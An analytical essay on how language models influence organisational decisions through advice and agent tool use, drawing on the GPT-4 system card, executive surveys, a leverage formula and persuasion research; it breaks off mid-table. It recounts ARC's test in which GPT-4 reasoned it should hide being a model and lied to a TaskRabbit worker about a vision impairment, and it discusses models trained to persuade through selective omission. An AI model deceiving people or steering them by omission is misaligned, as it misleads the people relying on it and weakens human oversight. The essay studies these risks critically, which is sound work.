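# Language models inside organisations: how advice, persuasion and access turn output into action

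## How a model's answer becomes an organisation's action

A language model is a program that generates text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next word, then train it further on human judgements of which replies are better. Companies, ministries and laboratories use such models to summarise documents, draft letters, write code and compare options. The output can affect the outside world through two channels. In the advice channel, a person reads the output and acts on it. In the tool channel, the output directly operates software, such as an e-mail account, a web form, a code repository or a payment system, whether or not anyone has read it. Leverage is how much a model changes outcomes in the world, through either channel, by what it writes or does inside an organisation.

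Tools matter most when the model runs as an agent, working in a loop to carry out tasks with many steps. An ordinary program, usually called a scaffold, sends the model a prompt containing a goal and a list of available actions. The model generates text that names one of those actions. The scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and sends it back to the model for the next step, until the task is finished or somebody stops it. A chatbot, by contrast, produces one reply and then waits for a person. *Trustworthy agents*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines an agent as a system that directs its own process and use of tools, rather than following a fixed script as older automation does.

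### One purchase, two channels

Suppose a hospital group is making an ordinary purchase of infusion pumps and receives six bids, each a hundred pages long. A buyer gives the bids to an assistant built on a language model, which returns a single page ranking the suppliers, with Supplier B first, and giving a paragraph of reasons. The buyer pastes the page into a memo. Nobody on the committee that reviews the purchase has time to read six hundred pages, so the committee reads the memo and approves B, and the finance office issues the order. The assistant had no authority over the purchase, but its recommendation led to a contract with Supplier B.

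Suppose the group also lets the assistant place small repeat orders. When the stock system shows that tubing is running low, the assistant looks up suppliers, fills in the order form and sends it. A person may or may not notice the choice of supplier on the monthly statement.

Both sorts of software are on the market. SAP is a German company whose software many large firms use for accounts and purchasing. Its *Joule Agents* catalogue lists a bid analysis agent that compares offers and highlights trade-offs, and a production planning agent that checks materials and capacity and automates the release of production orders. The trade publication SAPinsider reported that the bid agent, due in the first half of 2026, should calculate total costs from unit prices, shipping and payment terms. It also expected the agent to help colleagues who want to know why a supplier was recommended, and these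 colleagues are the least likely to have opened the bids.

Some of these products act before there is anything to compare. SAP lists a sourcing agent that shortlists suppliers. Such a filter can shape a decision without recommending anything, because a buyer cannot choose a supplier left off the list. According to ERP Today's *SAP Procurement Agents Are Reaching the Front Door of Spend Management*, SAP also planned an intake agent for June 2026 that routes purchase requests, checks them against company policy and categorises them before a buyer sees them. SAP's *Uniper* (2025) describes a much more modest use, an agent the energy company built to answer employees' questions about purchasing guidelines and the status of their requests. These accounts come from a vendor and the trade press that follows it, so they are better evidence of what the software is for than of how often buyers do what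 it recommends, for which they are poor evidence. The broader trend is clearer, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records a sharp rise in the deployment of agents during 2025 and an increase in their autonomy.

The pump example also shows the difference between a lean and deference. Suppose B and another bidder, D, are equally good, but the assistant's summaries tend to put B first. This is a lean, which means a tendency to favour one defensible option over another. It counts as a lean whatever the cause, which might simply be that B appears more often in the model's training text. If the buyer chooses B because the summary put it first, instead of forming a judgement, that is deference, and it would be even if B were the better choice.

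The term overreliance applies only where there is a right answer. For example, the summary gives B's payment term as 90 days when it is 30 in the bid, and the buyer trusts the summary too much to notice. If the buyer has the correct figure to hand and still goes with the summary, that is automation bias, the tendency to favour the output of an automated system over other evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, discusses automation bias among the risks to human autonomy.

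Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. A summary that uses true facts to make a good case for B can persuade legitimately. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, for example by inventing a deadline. All of these cases can occur without misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. Human oversight here means review by a person who has the information, time and authority to reject what a model proposes. A signature on a memo is not enough to meet that standard, and the hospital's committee had the authority but lacked the information and time.

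### What OpenAI wrote in March 2023

The concern is older than these products. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published a system card, a document in which a developer describes how it tested a model, what problems it found and what it did about them. The *GPT-4 System Card* draws on the work of more than 50 experts who probed the model before release. In a short section on interactions with other systems, OpenAI argued that companies deploy models like GPT-4 "not in isolation, but as part of complex systems" of tools, organisations, individuals, institutions and incentives. It concluded that developers should test powerful models in context, looking for harmful feedback loops among systems or between systems and people, and should leave a margin of safety because such loops are complex and emergent.

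OpenAI's examples of loops were algorithmic collusion, in which pricing programs come to coordinate with one another, and recommender systems that polarise their users. A more ordinary loop could form at the hospital if the assistant receives last year's orders as a guide to what the buyers like. Those orders reflect last year's summaries, which put B first. The new summaries favour B again, B's lead in orders grows, and the following year's record favours B even more strongly. An evaluator who looked at any single summary would probably pass it as fair, because the fault is in the loop between summaries and orders. Only a test that includes the buyers and their records could find it.

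The card's other main contribution is its account of overreliance, which OpenAI said happens in three ways. Users stop watching for errors because they trust the model, fail to provide the oversight a particular use needs, or take the model into fields where they lack the expertise to spot a mistake. OpenAI expected the problem to grow with a model's capability and reach, since mistakes become harder for an ordinary user to detect while general trust rises. It also wrote that hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in a model's output, can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users who find the model reliable on subjects they know extend that trust to subjects they don't.

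This requires the share of errors that buyers miss to rise by a larger factor than the error rate falls, which is a demanding condition. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an early assistant gets one summary in ten wrong and buyers catch 90 per cent of the mistakes. One summary in a hundred then misleads somebody unnoticed. A better assistant gets only one in fifty wrong, but buyers have learned to trust it and catch only 40 per cent of the mistakes, so 1.2 summaries in a hundred mislead somebody unnoticed. The error rate fell by a factor of five, while the share of errors that buyers missed rose by a factor of six. Even when this condition isn't met, the total number of unnoticed errors can still rise because people use the better assistant for more things, which is presumably why OpenAI mentioned reach as well as capability.

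OpenAI's forecast of overreliance rested on one trend it had documented, improving accuracy, and another it had not measured but thought likely, declining vigilance. In its internal tests, GPT-4 outperformed its predecessor, GPT-3.5, at avoiding hallucinations by 19 percentage points on general questions about the world and by 29 points when the model had to keep to material supplied with the question. Summarising bids resembles the second task.

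In the card, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 tends to hedge, and that some early studies suggested the hedging might foster overreliance, since users come to trust a model that seems careful. Users might also stop noticing the caveats over time. If so, a caveat under the ranking of pump suppliers is less effective than its author hopes. OpenAI also warned that dependence on a model could cause people to lose important skills. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes a later finding consistent with this, in which clinicians' rate of detecting tumours during colonoscopy was 6 per cent lower after several months of working with AI assistance. That is a single study, and colonoscopy software reads images, whereas a purchasing assistant writes prose. The finding is still relevant to oversight, because people who lose practice at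 reviewing get worse at it.

OpenAI gave much of the responsibility for remedies to the companies that build products with its models, asking them to document limitations and tell users to evaluate outputs critically. Its usage policies at the time prohibited using the models for high-risk government decisions, in areas such as law enforcement and asylum, and for legal or health advice. OpenAI also called for more research on evaluating persuasion, which it listed with long-horizon planning among the risky behaviours that might emerge.

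### Two demonstrations from the card

The card became famous for its account of a test by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. OpenAI had given ARC early access to GPT-4 to test whether the model could gather resources and copy itself to new computers without help. In one run, the model hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The model replied that it was not, and that it had a vision impairment.

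The full log in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* makes the episode look rather different from OpenAI's account, which is only a few lines long. The team prompted the model to hire a person to open an account at 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. The prompt supplied a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with 250 dollars on it. The team had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher acted as the browser, typing and clicking according to the model's output and returning each page as text. The researcher made some allowance for ambiguous commands.

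The model posted the job for 20 dollars and chose a worker, who opened the account. Logging in brought up another CAPTCHA. The model proposed handing the puzzle to a second copy of itself, which would have led nowhere, so the researcher replaced that line with a hint that the worker could solve it. The worker solved it from a screenshot. The worker did not ask about robots until the site displayed a further puzzle. The model first generated reasoning that it should not reveal what it was and should make up an excuse, and then generated the excuse. The worker solved this puzzle too, but the CAPTCHA had expired by the time the answer reached the website, and the researcher ended the run.

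The model produced the lie and the reasoning before it, with no human writing either, and that is a real result about manipulation. The rest is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. ARC deliberately permitted small interventions to explore abilities just beyond what models could do at the time, and it found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own. Those versions were early ones, and ARC could not train them further for the task. It is also unclear whether the lie changed anything, because a single run cannot show what would have happened without it. The worker had already solved one puzzle without asking questions and might well have solved the next for a customer who admitted to being a program.

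In the second demonstration, an expert tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemistry literature and commercial catalogues, and asked for a purchasable compound similar to a benign leukaemia drug. By chaining the tools together, the tester found alternatives that were for sale. OpenAI warned that the same approach could in principle start from a dangerous compound.

A footnote describes what happened when the tester tried to buy one of the proposed compounds. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address instead of a home address, but the compound still arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier knew of the tester's university post, had mishandled the parcel, or had some other reason. It wrote that there was some friction in some cases and that the question needed further investigation. The failed address check matters more here than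 the chemistry because it was the last safeguard between the model's output and the delivery, and another organisation ran it.

OpenAI stated that it had picked the card's examples to illustrate particular concerns, so neither shows how often such things happen. Nor are they a guide to what models can do in 2026. They do show the two channels in an early and rather clumsy form, with a researcher carrying out steps that software would later perform. Bengio and colleagues point out that when agents act autonomously, people find it harder to step in before a failure does harm.

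### The argument in five premises

The card presents its concern about organisations in parts, never as a single argument. For the ordinary case, those parts combine into an argument with five premises, each of which faces a serious objection.

1. Organisations consult models on decisions that matter. Staff may instead use them mostly for drafting, searching and coding, and keep the weighty choices to themselves.
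2. People adopt what the output recommends. Agreement is weak evidence of that, because people often ask about a choice they have already half made.
3. The organisation turns the decision into action. Budgets, committees and the checks of other firms stop or dilute many decisions before anything happens.
4. The model's lean is sometimes harmful. If both options are defensible, as the definition of a lean requires, taking one over the other should cost little.
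5. Review does not catch it. Most of what agents do has a person somewhere in the loop and is reversible, so mistakes should surface and people should correct them.

Models can therefore change outcomes for the worse through organisations whose staff all behave normally. This conclusion depends on every premise when the model acts through advice, but on fewer when it acts through tools, because nobody has to adopt a recommendation if the agent sends the order itself.

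Some figures support the optimistic view of review. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents, both in the company's coding product and among customers who connect to its models directly. According to the summary in Darwin's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, 80 per cent of actions by those customers' agents had some safeguard, 73 per cent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer.

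This is good evidence against the idea that agents act unsupervised throughout companies, but it is much less informative about the hospital. Almost half of the tool use was in software engineering, where people can test and reverse a change more easily than they can return a shipment of pumps. "In the loop in some way" covers both a person who studies each step and one who just clicks to approve. A count of actions taken with tools also leaves out advice, so the ranking that put Supplier B first would not appear as a risky action.

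The objections to the last two premises are also strongest in different cases. If B and D are equally good, a lean towards B does little harm in any one purchase, and a reviewer who checks that purchase will find no mistake. If B is plainly worse, the lean does more harm, but a competent reviewer has a mistake to find. The argument therefore depends on leans that look defensible to the reviewer and still do damage. Some of that damage appears only across many purchases. If the hospital group buys from B every time, D may stop bidding, and then B can raise its prices, though no single order was a mistake. How common such cases are is an empirical question, and I would put more weight on it than on whether a model's errors are dramatic.

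### A simple measure of leverage

The same chain can be written as a product. For decisions of one kind, the number that come out differently in a year because of the model is

N × c × d × (1 − r).

The table works through it for the hospital group's purchases. All the values are invented.

| Factor | Meaning | Invented value | Running result |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | decisions of this kind in a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
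| c | share on which staff consult the model | 0.5 | 500 |
| d | shift in the probability that the organisation picks the option the output favours | 0.2 | 100 |
| 1 − r | share of changed decisions that stand, where r is the share reversed on review | 0.75 | 75 |

So staff consult the assistant on 500 purchases, and its output changes their decision on 100. Review reverses 25 of those changes, leaving 75 decisions that differ from what they would have been without the assistant.

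People misread the factor d more often than the others. Suppose buyers would choose the assistant's recommended supplier half the time without the assistant and 70 per cent of the time with it, so that d is 0.2. Over 500 orders, an observer who only counted agreement would see buyers follow the recommendation 350 times and might conclude that the assistant controls the department's purchasing, although 250 of those orders would have gone to the same supplier anyway. Measuring d in practice requires experiments on deference.

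The formula also works for the tool channel if c is the share of decisions that the agent carries out itself, and d is the difference between how often the agent picks an option and how often staff would have picked it. Suppose the agent handles a tenth of the 1,000 purchases and always orders from B, where staff would have done so half the time, and a tenth of the orders it changes are cancelled. That gives 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 changed decisions, more than half the effect of the advice channel from a fifth as many purchases. These numbers are also invented, but they show why letting an agent act on a few decisions can matter as much as having staff ask a model for advice on many.

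In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) break a related risk into similar factors: how often a decision arises, whether the person discusses it with an AI system, whether the system attempts to persuade, whether the attempt succeeds and whether anyone carries out the decision. They then multiply these by the impact of the harm. They count only communication that misleads or manipulates, while d also includes the effect of a plain ranking that nobody designed to persuade. They also note that a specious argument can put a reviewer on guard and lower the chance of a bad decision, which means that d can be negative.

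A count of changed decisions doesn't measure whether the changes were good. An assistant that steers buyers away from an unreliable supplier has leverage too. The count also doesn't reflect the stakes. Seventy-five changed orders for tubing may matter less than one changed choice of the system that runs the intensive care unit. r is also unlikely to be the same for both, because organisations tend to review expensive decisions more closely. A better measure would weight each decision by how much depends on it and estimate the factors separately for large and small decisions.

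Dependence between decisions is harder to correct for. An average of 75 changes a year could mean about 75 every year, or 150 in one year and none in the next if one version of the model has a lean of 0.4 and its successor has none. In the year with 150, the changes all go in the same direction, and a supplier may not survive that. One decision can also settle many others, as when a framework contract signed in January determines a hundred orders by December. The formula also covers only one organisation, when many may be using the same model. Correlated advice is advice that errs in the same direction for many organisations because it comes from the same or similar models. OpenAI's card gives the example of several banks consulting GPT-4 about the same economic risks.

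## Access to decision-makers: who consults models and what they get to see

The argument began from the premise that organisations consult models on decisions that matter. When people ask matters as well as how often. If one buyer asks a model which of forty suppliers to invite, and another has already chosen Supplier B and asks for help wording the letter, both have consulted it, but only the first gives it much chance to change the outcome. In what follows, access means the stage of a decision at which a model's output reaches the people making that decision.

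### Five stages at which a model can enter

| Stage | At the hospital group | What a reviewer would need in order to spot a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | The assistant flags the pump contract for renewal and leaves a failing bed supplier off the list | The matters left off |
| Summarising evidence | It reduces six bids to one page | The bids |
| Listing options | It names three suppliers out of forty | The other thirty-seven |
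| Recommending | It ranks B first | The reasons, and the case for the runner-up |
| Drafting the decision | It writes the order, with a three-year term | The terms nobody discussed |

A model that recommends an option late in a decision doesn't necessarily have more influence than one that summarises evidence or draws up a shortlist earlier. A committee member who disagrees with a recommendation knows what to dispute, but she can't dispute what a shortlist or summary omits unless she knows it is missing. *AI is entering the boardroom, but can executives trust its advice?*, a Gulf News opinion piece in favour of real-time data, similarly distinguishes between organising evidence, suggesting options and recommending. It argues that each needs a different level of scrutiny but doesn't rank them. For an organisation with little time to review, the early stages look harder to supervise.

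A model's advice also depends on what it gets to see. The assistant can read the bids, which the bidders wrote, and whatever files the hospital has connected. It has no access to the phone call in which a ward sister complains about B's pumps. As the Gulf News piece points out, a recommendation can be sound given the information supplied and still be wrong when somebody acts on it.

### What executives say about themselves

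Surveys of executives rarely separate these stages, which makes their results hard to interpret. ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* reported the best-known survey, which found that 62 per cent of UK leaders use AI to make most of their decisions and 46 per cent rely on it more than on their colleagues' advice. Seventy per cent second-guess their own judgement when it conflicts with the AI's recommendation, and 27 per cent use AI for hiring and firing. Using AI to make a decision could mean anything from asking for a summary to accepting a ranking.

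The survey had 200 respondents. According to CMOtech UK, the software company Confluent commissioned it and the market research agency 3Gem carried it out in the second half of 2025. Confluent sells systems that stream data in real time, and its page for the report, *Quick Thinking 2.0*, lists the finding that 85 per cent of leaders want to hire a dedicated data streaming engineer. That is hard to believe of British business in general, and it should lower confidence in the survey's other figures. The page also lists the finding that 59 per cent still frequently rely on gut instinct, which the coverage mostly left out.

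News outlets described the findings slightly differently. DIGIT wrote that 46 per cent "would rely" on AI over colleagues, which describes a hypothetical choice, whereas ITPro described current practice. Wilkins's *Study Finds That Execs Are Already Outsourcing Their Thinking to AI* credited 3Gem but did not mention Confluent. The Gulf News piece attributed the 62 per cent, which represented 124 people in Britain, to "recent research" on executives. It named neither the country nor the sponsor, so the figure appears to describe executives in general.

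ПРАЙМ's *Axios* (2026), a Russian agency's account of a report by the American outlet Axios, describes a larger survey by the research and media company Charter. In August 2026 Charter questioned about 5,000 US office workers who use AI in their jobs, all at companies with at least 100 people. Of the 503 executives, 32.8 per cent said they trust AI more than their own judgement, compared with 34.8 per cent of the 1,547 managers and 16.3 per cent of the 2,952 other employees. The two-point difference between executives and managers is within sampling error, but the gap between either group and the other employees is much too large to be explained that way.

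*Üst düzey yöneticiler yapay zekaya neden kendilerinden daha çok güveniyor?* ("Why do senior executives trust AI more than themselves?"), in the Turkish newspaper Sabah, says the executives in Charter's survey were answering about critical decisions. ПРАЙМ reports their answer as trust in general, and adds that Charter did not check whether executives follow AI's advice on important decisions. The survey also left out people who don't use AI at work, so "a third of executives" means a third of those who already use it.

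Brian Elliott, one of Charter's researchers, attributed the gap to the pressure on senior people to answer many questions at once, since AI lets them sound quick and confident without knowing the details. According to Sabah's article, models write excellent summaries for bosses but do less well on specific, complicated problems. Executives may also trust models more, then, because they mostly use them for the tasks that models do best.

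Other surveys, nearly all from companies that sell software, produce almost any number a reader might want:

- Fortune (2025) reported research by SAP in which 74 per cent of executives had more confidence in AI than in colleagues or friends for business advice.
- A survey by WalkMe, which Dallas Express' *Executives Love AI, Workers Don’t* (2026) covered, found that 61 per cent of executives and 9 per cent of workers trust AI for complex, business-critical decisions.
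- Kulp (2025), in *Business leaders still don’t trust AI agents, Harvard survey shows*, described a poll of more than 600 technology leaders by Workato and Harvard Business Review, in which 6 per cent fully trusted agents with essential business processes from end to end.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because SAP asked about advice while Workato asked about handing over a whole process. A survey of 2,700 decision-makers for the software company SAS shows the same pattern within one sample. About three-quarters trusted generative AI and 66 per cent trusted agents, according to Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026). Executives seem readier to take a model's advice than to let it act, which is consistent with models having more influence through advice than through direct action. Both surveys that looked for the seniority gap, Charter's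 and WalkMe's, found it, but their estimates differ so much that the gap's existence is more credible than either estimate of its size.

### How much executives use models

The best evidence on actual use comes from central banks. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. In the American and British panels, staff recruit respondents by telephone, confirm who they are and pay them nothing. This matters because paid online surveys of groups like senior executives can attract impostors, whose share was as high as 80 per cent in earlier research cited by the paper. If 3Gem recruited its 200 leaders that way, the error from impostors could be far larger than the sampling error of about seven percentage points either way.

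Most of these executives use AI, but usually only for a short time. In a typical working week, 28 per cent don't use it at all, 41 per cent use it for up to an hour, 24 per cent for one to five hours and 7 per cent for more than five. The average is 1.5 hours overall and 1.4 in Britain.

Only 31 per cent of those in the central banks' data use AI for more than an hour a week, which is difficult to reconcile with the claim that 62 per cent of leaders use it for most of their decisions. If British executives follow the same pattern, at least half of that 62 per cent would have to be using AI for most of their decisions in an hour a week or less. That is possible if they ask quick questions and count small choices as decisions, but many of them probably just agreed with a statement that sounded roughly right. Deloitte, a consultancy with its own interest in the subject, found that 60 per cent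 of executives regularly use AI to *support* decisions, a milder claim that fits the data on hours quite well.

Use of AI by companies as a whole also looks shallow on some measures. Of the firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed, 69 per cent use some form of AI, including robotics and image processing, but 41 per cent use language models to generate text. About nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. KPMG (2026) reported that 26 per cent of UK companies use AI in everyday work, up from 18 per cent in the first quarter, but with only 116 British respondents the rise could easily be due to chance. Associations Now's *Can AI Make Executive Decisions?* contrasts Confluent's figures with a finding by the accounting firm PwC that 14 per cent of workers use AI daily.

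This doesn't show that models have little access, for two reasons. The hours an executive spends with a chatbot don't include time spent reading documents that somebody else produced with one. Every member of the hospital committee could truthfully report no use, even though the memo they were reading came from the assistant. Productivity can also stay flat while many decisions change, since buying from B instead of an equally good D doesn't affect it.

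Use is also rising fast. In Britain, the share of executives who never use AI at work fell from 45 to 25 per cent in less than a year, and average use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. Those figures end in January 2026, so they probably understate use in autumn 2026.

### Which choices people keep for themselves

Usage records don't rely on people to report their own habits accurately. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's tool for writing and running software, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and sorted them into planning, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and execution, such as which files to change. It then attributed each decision to the person or to Claude. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions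 and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

So people mostly kept the choices that set the direction. The result is limited evidence about organisations because it comes from the company that sells the tool, another model did the classifying, and the analysis left out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. Programmers also tend to know what they want before they start. The attribution is least informative about the early stages of access. If Claude proposes three designs and the user picks one, a classifier could reasonably credit the user with the decision, even though Claude chose the options.

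Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes a broader study with similar findings. Three outside groups studied roughly 250,000 conversations, using aggregated results from Anthropic rather than raw text. People delegated consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations, and were especially likely to bring such tasks when they wanted professional guidance on law or money. But in nearly three-quarters of the conversations they set the direction while Claude assisted, and they typically adapted its answers before using them.

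That is reasonably strong evidence that people bring models work that matters, and it weakens the idea that they let the model decide when they do. It doesn't settle how much the model still influences their decisions. The researchers found that users varied in how well they understood what Claude gave them, and a person can steer a conversation and still depend on the model for every fact.

Workers describe themselves as firmly in charge. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) found that 86 per cent of surveyed AI users said they treat its output as a starting point. CPA Practice Advisor's *Workplace Trust in AI* reported a survey for the résumé service Resume Now in which 97 per cent turned first to their own judgement or a colleague's when making a decision. These answers flatter the people who gave them, and deserve about as much weight as the Confluent answers, which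 flattered AI. Even taken at face value, they concern who makes the final choice, and output used as a starting point can still influence that choice a good deal.

### How an adviser gains influence without a false statement

A one-page summary of six hundred pages has to select what to include. Economists have worked out how much influence this selection can give, using a model called Bayesian persuasion that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) describes it as a game between a sender, who wants a certain action, and a receiver, who chooses the action.

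1. Sender and receiver share a prior, which is a belief about how likely each state of the world is.
2. The sender publicly commits to a rule that fixes how likely each message is in each state.
3. The state occurs, and the rule produces a message.
4. The receiver updates the prior by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and takes the action that is best for the receiver.

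Suppose a hospital manager approves a project only if it is at least 50 per cent likely to be good. Of 100 proposals, 30 are good. An adviser who wants as many approvals as possible writes the summaries. Without summaries, the manager would approve nothing, because any given proposal has only a 30 per cent chance of being good. If the adviser discloses everything, the manager approves the 30 good projects.

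The adviser can get more approvals with a cruder test, one that passes every good project and three-sevenths of the bad ones. Three-sevenths of 70 is 30, so 60 projects pass, half of them good. By Bayes' rule,

P(good | pass) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

The manager knows all this and approves all 60, since each of them just meets the standard.

No test can do better, because at least half of the projects the manager approves must be good and there are only 30 good ones, so the manager can approve at most 60. More generally, the receiver's beliefs after each message, weighted by how often the rule produces that message, must average out to the prior. Here, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow's solution can be drawn on a graph of the chance of approval against the manager's belief that a project is good. The chance is zero for beliefs below 0.5 and one from 0.5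 upwards. A straight line from the origin to the top of that step has a height of 0.6 at the prior of 0.3, which is the highest overall chance of approval the adviser can achieve.

The manager gains nothing from the cruder test. Suppose a good project is worth 1 to the hospital and a bad one is worth −1, so 50 per cent is the sensible threshold. Full disclosure is then worth 30. The cruder test yields 30 good projects and 30 bad ones, which are worth zero in total, the same as with no adviser.

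The adviser can do this using only true statements. For example, all 100 proposals might have a sound clinical case, while the 70 bad ones also carry a maintenance cost that wipes out the savings. The adviser could describe the clinical case in every summary but mention the maintenance cost for only 40 of the bad projects.

### When the manager doesn't know the rule

The figure of 60 depends on the manager knowing the adviser's rule and on the adviser sticking to it. If the manager wrongly assumes that a summary would always mention a ruinous cost, they will take its absence as proof that the project is good. The adviser can then leave the cost out every time, and the manager will approve all 100 projects, 70 of them bad. The mistake lasts until somebody compares the approvals with how the projects turned out. The adviser also gains if the manager overestimates the share of good proposals.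 If the manager believes it is 40 per cent when it is really 30, the adviser can pass two-thirds of the bad ones and get about 77 approvals.

If the manager understands the adviser's motives but no rule binds the adviser, the manager would approve nothing, because the adviser would be tempted to pass every proposal and a pass would carry no information. The manager can also require evidence that anyone can check, such as a maintenance figure for every proposal, and treat a missing figure as a bad sign. Approvals then return to the 30 good projects. A form with a compulsory line for maintenance costs would be enough, provided the manager knows to ask about maintenance.

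A language model in ordinary use resembles the adviser in that its habits of including and omitting information stay fairly stable until somebody changes the model or its instructions, which is something like a commitment. But the manager usually doesn't know those habits, so the hospital is closer to the case with 100 approvals than to the textbook one with 60. The important difference is that an ordinary assistant has no stake in approvals, so there is no reason to expect its omissions to maximise them. The theory gives the most that a purposeful adviser could achieve and doesn't predict what a careless one will do. Because the assistant's habits are stable, the hospital could measure them by giving it 70 old proposals that the hospital knows to be bad and counting how many summaries leave out the reason.

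Real managers don't update by Bayes' rule either. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collects several formulas from psychology and economics for how people depart from it. In one, a conservative receiver moves only part of the way from the prior to the belief given by Bayes' rule. Suppose the hospital manager moves 80 per cent of the way. A pass that should raise the belief to 0.5 now raises it only to 0.46, and the manager rejects everything. To win approval, the adviser has to make a pass strong enough evidence to raise a Bayesian's belief to 0.55, which allows about 55 approvals. The conservative manager therefore gets better information than a Bayesian one would.

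Another formula describes people who underweight the base rate, which here is the fact that most proposals are bad. If the manager raises the prior probabilities to the power of one half before combining them with the evidence, the adviser can get about 76 approvals. Whether human error helps or hurts the adviser therefore depends on which kind of error it is.

### Language models in persuasion games

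Cheng and You tested whether models can play the sender. They took contested claims from collections of human arguments and debates, had one model try to move another towards each claim, and measured how far the second model's stance shifted in the sender's favour. The senders included DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the receiver was a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 produced substantially larger shifts, and they adapted what they disclosed in ways that matched the theory. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, with three billion parameters, by rewarding it for successful persuasion. Its persuasiveness became comparable to that of the large models, and it also improved with receivers it had not trained against.

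The training result is the more worrying of the two because it suggests that strategic disclosure is easy to instil once somebody chooses to reward it. The experiment is weak evidence about managers. The receiver was a small model, and the forty-five human participants only judged whether its changes of mind were reasonable. Nobody tried to persuade them. The senders had instructions to persuade, so the results measure their ability to do so rather than what an assistant does when asked for a neutral summary. In the training set-up, the receiver saw the message without the sender's rule, which makes its position closer to that of a manager who has to guess how an adviser works. All the senders were old models by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may score higher.

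Cheng, Shen and colleagues studied something closer to a decision on evidence. They used transcripts from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, dating from 1674 to 1913, and broke each trial into separate pieces of testimony. A model played the court and had to convict or acquit after each of three rounds. They ran each trial in two versions with the same evidence, putting the items most favourable to conviction first in one and last in the other. Large models updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires and were partly insensitive to the order, while small models were noisier.

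The researchers also trained small models as persuaders. Practising against simulated decision-makers with various biases, instead of only against ideal Bayesian ones, increased the average change in belief by between 2.5 and 12 per cent, even when the target was GPT-5-mini, a more capable model. A persuader can apparently benefit from learning what errors different kinds of people make. The gains were modest, though, and the targets were again models. The court had also seen every piece of evidence by the third round, whatever the order, whereas a busy manager who stops after the first page of a summary has seen only what the model put there.

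## Deference: adopting a model's view without noticing

The targets in those persuasion experiments were other models, but the argument's second premise is that people adopt what a model recommends. Agreement alone can't establish that, so a researcher has to vary the recommendation at random and see whether people's choices change with it. Researchers have mostly studied reliance on AI using questions that have a correct answer, and many decisions at work don't have one.

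### Overreliance needs an answer key

A researcher who knows the correct answers can sort each decision to accept or reject advice into four outcomes. Accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice are both appropriate. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professional readers of mammograms interpreted cases with and without software that detects possible tumours. The researchers knew which cases had cancer, so they could count the misses, and the six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used the software.

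The wrong payment term in the hospital's summary was a mistake of the same kind. But suppose the buyer has to decide whether a low price should outweigh a poor repair record. Two competent buyers could disagree about that after reading every page of every bid. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a paper by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin that Anthropic published in October 2026, calls these decisions judgment calls, meaning that the evidence supports more than one defensible answer and the choice depends on the assumptions of whoever makes it. None of the four outcomes applies here. A buyer who adopts the assistant's view on every judgment call makes no mistake that an examiner could mark, even though that view has decided the matter.

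Researchers can still measure this kind of deference by randomly assigning people to an adviser that favours one option or an adviser that favours the alternative, then comparing what the two groups choose. They do not need to know which option is correct.

### The trial at a fictional farming cooperative

Herdağdelen and colleagues recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what causes what, and cast each as lead analyst for a fictional cooperative called Greenfields. The cooperative subsidised a voluntary advisory service for farms, and its board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 per cent. The analysts received observational data, which record what farms happened to do outside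 any experiment. They worked with Claude Code and submitted an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the researchers' diagram of the five decisions.

| Decision | Two defensible options | Why the choice can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | Advice that cuts a farm's costs without raising its harvest counts only under the second |
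| Comparison | Adjusting levels, or difference-in-differences | The first compares enrolled farms with others after allowing for known differences; the second compares how much each group changed over time |
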